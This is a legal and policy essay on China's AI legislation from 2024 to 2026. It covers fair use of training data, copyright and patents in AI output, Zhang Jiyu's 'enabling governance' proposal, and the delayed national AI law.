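A developer that trains a chatbot on novels could argue that people buy novels to read them, while training uses them to teach a model how language works. The argument is weaker for a company that trains a legal research tool on a competitor's case summaries, because both products serve the same customers. Those are roughly the facts of the Westlaw case in the United States, in which a federal court rejected the defence of fair use (use that needs no permission) in 2025. *人工智能数据训练的合理使用路径证成* (2025) compares that case with a Chinese one about the character Ultraman and finds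 that the courts reached opposite conclusions. The article supports a flexible fair use rule for training and recommends that a statute or judicial interpretation confirm that the rule applies and set its limits.

Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) notes that China's Copyright Law has no exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. Article 24 would therefore change the law in developers' favour. Its marking requirement is harder to apply, because a large model may be trained on billions of pages and the draft does not specify where the marks should go or how detailed they must be.

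The Supreme People's Court considered the question and left it open. According to An, supporters of fair use told the drafters that training resembles human learning, usually does not reproduce the works, and would be extremely expensive if developers had to ask every owner. Opponents answered that models sometimes reproduce works or generate content that competes with them. They also objected to treating commercial and non-commercial training alike, and argued that existing copyright law leaves no room for the exception. Article 24 addresses the competition objection, at least in its wording, by excluding uses that unreasonably harm the owner. The objection about existing law would no longer apply if the legislature passed the article.

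The cost argument is probably the strongest one for developers. Li Mingxuan (2025) applies it to property rights in data in *论大模型训练数据的合理使用*, arguing that the data has too many owners and is too hard to trace for a market in licences to work. Li also works at Renmin University, but that doesn't show that Zhang Jiyu holds the same view.

Zhang Jiyu's 2022 proposal for certifying who owns a work bears on the cost argument. If developers could use such a register, they could find owners and buy licences in bulk more cheaply, which would weaken the case for free use of registered works. This inference goes beyond Zhang's proposal, which concerns infringing copies on platforms and is not a position on training.

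The guidelines did give rights holders some help in proving infringement. Judge Li Jian explained at the court's press conference that an owner must first show that the AI generated the disputed content and that this content is substantially similar to the owner's work (Liu Yan, 2026, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*). A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model runs. The marks in Article 24 could give owners part of this information without a lawsuit.

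The court did set a rule for personal information. Article 6 generally lets developers train, within a reasonable scope, on information that is already lawfully public, unless the person it concerns has expressly refused. Developers need consent if the use has a major effect on that person. Article 24 of the draft gives copyright owners no similar right to refuse.

The court amended its interpretation on copyright disputes with effect from 1 September 2026, partly to refine how judges apply fair use, according to Lexis China's *SPC Amends Judicial Interpretation on Copyright Civil Disputes* (2026). The guidelines that followed six days later still did not settle the question of training. Until it is ready to make a rule, the court plans to guide judges through reference cases and answers to their questions.

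### Who owns what AI produces

Under Article 36 of the draft, copyright or patent law can protect AI output that meets the usual conditions, depending on how much the user contributed. The owner must be a person, company or other legal entity, so an AI system cannot own the rights. The provider and user can agree on who owns the output, and without a clear agreement the rights go to the user. Anyone who claims protection must disclose whether AI generated most of the content.

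The court left copyright in AI output open too, because its drafters disagreed, but lower courts have been deciding such cases. In one that the Beijing Internet Court published in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a man made a portrait of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Another person cropped out his watermark and used the picture in an online article. The court protected the picture as a work of art because the man had chosen the model, written the prompts, set the parameters and adjusted the result to his own taste.

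Later decisions were stricter. *Intellectual Property 2026* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same court rejected a claim in September 2025 because the claimant could not provide complete records of how the content was made. Two months later a Shanghai court held that prompts written as a loose list were only ideas, which copyright does not protect. Article 36 would not have settled these cases, since it makes protection depend on the user's contribution without specifying how much is enough or how to prove it.

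The guidelines are clearer on patents. A person who uses AI to make an invention is its inventor if they contributed creatively to its substantive features. An invention without a substantial human contribution cannot be patented. An invention that involves AI must also solve a technical problem using technical means that follow natural laws, which would exclude an algorithm that is only a mathematical method.

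## Zhang Jiyu's case for enabling governance and the delayed national law, 2024 to 2026

Zhang Jiyu's 2024 article on "enabling AI governance" (赋能型人工智能治理) appeared in *China Legal Science* (中国法学), the journal of the China Law Society. Zhang argues that China lacks much of the capacity it needs to govern AI, and urgently needs more in six areas: technological innovation, risk control, self-regulation by companies, government regulation, supervision by society, and international cooperation. Zhang therefore holds that the first task of governance should be to build the capacity to develop AI in a safe and trustworthy way.

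Four of the six areas concern control, although "enabling" sounds like a programme for industry. On this view, a regulator who cannot examine a model needs help as much as a laboratory that is short of chips.

Zhang's core ideas are that governance should be people-centred and development-oriented. Zhang derives four principles from them: AI for good, tolerance combined with prudence, agile governance and sustainable development. Chinese policy documents have used most of these phrases for years, but Zhang's decision to put capacity first is distinctive.

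### The five mechanisms

Zhang Jiyu puts the rule of law at the centre and proposes five mechanisms under it, one of which is to integrate legal and technical governance. Zhang's earlier proposals on copyright also combined the two. AI labelling is a comparable case. A law can require an invisible mark in every generated video, but this does little for the public until platforms agree on a format and have software to read the mark.

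Zhang also wants shared governance, in which the parties communicate and cooperate. This would help regulators, who usually learn about a model's weaknesses after its developer does, and sometimes after outside researchers do. It could also blur responsibility if a company treats consultation as a substitute for making its own decision.

The proposed safe harbours "suited to AI development" are harder to design. The safe harbour for online platforms protects a company that hosts what others upload, whereas a chatbot writes its own output. Lin and Guan (2025) make this point about American copyright law in *From Safe Harbours to AI Harbours*. Their "AI harbour" would grant immunity in return for duties that depend on a company's role, such as requiring a data supplier to disclose where its data came from.

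Chinese scholars have suggested conditions too. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (April 2025) reported on an updated expert text that would strengthen the safe harbour for generative AI providers accused of infringement. In May, Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin published an essay on open-source models, which the newsletter AI Safety in China summarises. They would exempt a developer from some duties, such as registering its algorithm, only if the model is non-profit. Releasing the weights alone would not count as openness. The developer would also have to publish risk assessments, build in safeguards and fix flaws that users report. These terms are much stricter than the blanket exemption in the scholars' draft, which Zhang Linghan led a year earlier. According to the newsletter, developers probably could not meet all of them, since monitoring how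 people use an open model may be impossible.

Under a safe harbour, if the company whose program missed a patient's tumour had met every condition, the patient would bear the loss herself. Zhang Jiyu's proposed AI safety insurance could cover that loss. Zhang lists it among social safeguards, which suggests that it is meant at least partly to protect injured people. But the scholars' draft only encourages companies to buy insurance, so a patient could still face a company that is immune from liability and uninsured.

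Insurers would have difficulty setting premiums, because they base them on past losses and a new kind of model has few. Thousands of hospitals may also run the same model, so one flaw could lead to claims from all of them at once.

The remaining mechanism is supervision that adapts as the technology changes and rewards companies for developing AI for good. A regulator might inspect a company with a good record less often, or let it try a product on a small scale before all the rules apply. Lin Huanmin recommends such trials, known as regulatory sandboxes, in *论人工智能立法的基本路径* (2024), published in the same issue of the journal. Lin wants an AI law to create broad new rights and regulators to adjust the details as they learn from experiments. Both approaches depend on regulators who can tell a safe company from one with good paperwork, and Zhang considers regulators' capacity too weak.

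### When safety and speed conflict

Suppose a company needs six weeks to test a chatbot for dangerous behaviour, and a competitor will launch in two. If better tools cut the testing to one week, the company no longer has to choose between safety and speed. Many everyday disputes between the two are probably of this kind. Zhang Jiyu's argument is strong in these cases, because spending on testing tools and trained inspectors improves both somewhat.

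Rules alone would not achieve this, because a company can fill in the required forms even if it lacks the skill to run the tests properly. China's national standards on generative AI security, which took effect in November 2025, list 31 risks and set numerical benchmarks for testing them. According to AI Safety in China, the standards are formally voluntary, but in practice companies have to follow them to register.

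Now suppose the faster test shows that the chatbot gives real help with making a biological weapon, and nobody at the company knows how to remove that ability. Better testing has revealed a conflict between safety and speed. The company could delay the release, or release the chatbot with a filter that sometimes fails. However good the company is at testing, choosing between these options requires a rule about who decides and what result blocks a release.

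Zhang's core ideas do not provide this rule. "People-centred" suggests delay and "development-oriented" suggests release, and the article's abstract does not rank them. "Tolerance and prudence" combines both attitudes. In Chinese regulation it has usually meant letting a new business grow under observation and intervening when problems appear. This approach suits a shopping app better than an AI model whose weights cannot be recalled once released.

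Zhang may expect narrower laws to settle such conflicts. Zhang's 2025 copyright article with Wang Saifei does this for recommendation services, although the extra care it requires costs platforms money. A comparable rule for dangerous capabilities would have to specify when a developer must stop.

Other scholars have proposed different approaches. Wang Yi of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) that AI legislation is stuck because people treat efficiency, safety and innovation as values to trade against each other. Wang Yi would make trust the purpose of the law, reasoning that clear duties and reliable remedies give people the stable expectations that all three values need. *中国人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, traces many AI risks to a mismatch between 能 (roughly, ability) and 智 (roughly, intelligence). It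 warns against regulation driven by "risk anxiety" and calls for rules that fit what a system can do and the task it performs.

Trust has the same problem as capacity. A release that users welcome now and regret later raises trust and then destroys it, so someone still has to choose. But Wang Yi does propose a specific instrument, a dedicated AI law with graded duties. Wang thinks China's scattered provisions leave some matters unregulated and regulate others twice.

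### The AI Law leaves the State Council's plan

The State Council's 2024 plan repeated the 2023 entry for a draft AI Law. The new plan in May 2025 dropped that title and referred only to "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI". The legislature's plan kept the similarly general wording it had used the year before. AI Safety in China wrote that the State Council appeared to have taken a step back.

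Zhang Linghan offered a different reading in essays for *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily*. She argued that legislative plans are not rigid blueprints, and that the new wording meant a broader strategy in which the government would add AI provisions to laws it was already revising and issue "small, fast, and targeted" regulations, with comprehensive legislation to come later. She gave the example of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which was under revision and could cover assisted driving.

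That part of her account has held up well. On 25 August 2026, Justice Minister He Rong presented a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law to the Standing Committee. Under the bill, according to *People's Daily*, a self-driving car could use public roads only after it passed a test on following traffic rules and its owner registered it. The manufacturer or importer would be penalized for the car's traffic violations, and the police ministry would lead the drafting of detailed rules on this. Companies could not exaggerate what their self-driving functions do. The bill would also forbid platforms from using algorithms to push delivery riders and other workers into breaking traffic rules.

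The legislature had already added AI to another statute, the Cybersecurity Law, which it revised in October 2025 with effect from 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Much of this resembles Zhang Jiyu's list of capacities, though the resemblance does not show influence. The article gives tasks to the state, but it neither requires developers to test their models nor decides who pays when a model causes harm.

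Calls for more legislation continued in the meantime, but none committed the government to a single AI law. A national security white paper of May 2025 called for faster AI-related legislation, and the law firm HSF Kramer notes a proposal from National People's Congress representatives that June. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted recommendations for the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Cao (2026) reports in *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* that they called for stronger AI governance through better laws, regulations and policies.

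### One law or many small rules

The argument for small rules rests largely on uncertainty. In Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao Xu of Fudan University observes that the wider effects of something new may take about ten years to become visible, and recommends "moving fast in small steps". Wayne Wei Wang (2025) of the University of Hong Kong also favours a phased strategy, in which local experiments and rules for particular sectors lead to national standards.

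This is largely how China has proceeded. Legal 500 calls it a "small-incision" approach and lists rules on AI agents and companion services among those that China introduced or put into effect in 2026. The companion rules, in force since 15 July, go into detail that a general AI law would be unlikely to include. The law firm Merits & Tree explains in its digest *人工智能月刊* (2026) that providers may not design a product to replace real social contact, control users' psychology or make them dependent.

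The cities of Xiamen and Hangzhou also published draft AI regulations for comment in July 2026. Both drafts mainly promote the industry, with some provisions on safety. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state magazine *Liaowang*, describes local legislation as a way to explore more forward-looking safety rules. But local governments compete for AI companies, so their drafts are more likely to produce useful ideas about subsidies than about limits.

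The method's weakness is that it addresses only problems people have already noticed. The national standards on generative AI, for example, deal with the harms of products in use, such as discrimination and prohibited content. A technical document that preceded them mentioned deception, self-replication and the ability to create malware or biological and chemical weapons. According to AI Safety in China, the published draft of the standards omitted this reference, and the final version did not restore it. If the first serious accident with a more capable model is very large, a rule written afterwards will come too late.

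Small rules also leave gaps, since ministries cannot create licences on their own. Safe harbours like those Zhang Jiyu proposes would probably need a statute too, or at least a judicial interpretation, because a ministry cannot rewrite civil liability by itself. Zhang's agile supervision would work with either one statute or many small rules. The article's abstract calls for governance centred on the rule of law but does not favour either approach or propose a date for one.

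A single law would not by itself close these gaps. A narrow regulation on testing the most capable models could do more for safety than the draft by Zhang Linghan and colleagues, which sets no capability threshold. The better argument for a comprehensive law is that it would have the legal force that departmental rules lack.

### The position in late 2026

Official language about a law became stronger during 2026. In March, He Rong promised faster research on AI legislation, as Xinhua reported in *Minister* (2026), though such research can go on for a long time without a bill. He Rong was firmer on aviation, saying the government would introduce regulations on airspace management that year.

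In April, Wang Hongyu set out his views in the journal *Studies on Intelligent Society*. He heads a division in the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, which works on bills for the Standing Committee. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) describes his approach as tailored, with new priorities but much continuity with earlier policy. That description fits a law adapted to particular risks at least as well as a broad code.

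The State Council's 2026 plan followed in May, with the approval of the Party's Central Committee. It promised to "accelerate comprehensive legislation" on AI, according to techieray (2026), in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* gives the same account. The promise went further than the 2025 plan, which had not mentioned comprehensive legislation. But the 2026 plan did not restore the entry from the 2023 and 2024 plans, which had named a draft law and the body that would receive it.

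The title "AI Law" returned on 31 July, when Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, said the government would speed up the legislative process for such a law. He wanted the law to offer an approach to governance with Chinese characteristics, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. He also spoke of monitoring risks and responding to AI's effects on jobs and income.

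On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and safety standards for the whole life of a system. The government seems to want a general law and specific ones at the same time, much as Hu Ming and Hong Tao had recommended in 2024.

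The next day Liu Taizong, a senior prosecutor, told a conference in Wuzhen that prosecutors would help to develop legal frameworks "such as the AI law" (China Daily, *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth*, 2026). People in several parts of the state now speak as though there will be an AI law, but neither Wang Ruomeng nor Liu gave a date.

The legislature's agenda gives less reason to expect a general AI law soon. The Legislative Affairs Commission's list of bills for the August session covered medical insurance, farmland, bankruptcy and several other subjects, but did not include one. In November the Standing Committee's leaders discussed bills on public interest litigation, Antarctica, water and cross-border corruption, and amendments to 15 laws. The only item specifically about AI in Xinhua's account of the meeting was the approval of an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation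 Organization, an international body headquartered in Shanghai.

Caixin noted on 4 November that China still had no national law specifically on AI, and no official draft is public. Academics have kept writing their own, and Caixin reported in October that a group at Zhejiang University had released another. Officials may have an internal text, since ministries often circulate drafts before publishing them, but they have not mentioned one publicly.

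"Delayed" describes the national AI law more accurately than "stalled", provided that it does not imply a known new date. "Stalled" reasonably describes the bill that the State Council listed in 2023, which had not reached the Standing Committee more than three years later. But it does not fit AI legislation as a whole, given the new rules, the Cybersecurity Law and the traffic bill, and it does not reflect the change in official language since May 2026. The Standing Committee usually considers a bill three times, at sessions about two months apart, so even if an AI bill appeared at the next session, it would probably not pass before the spring or summer of 2027.
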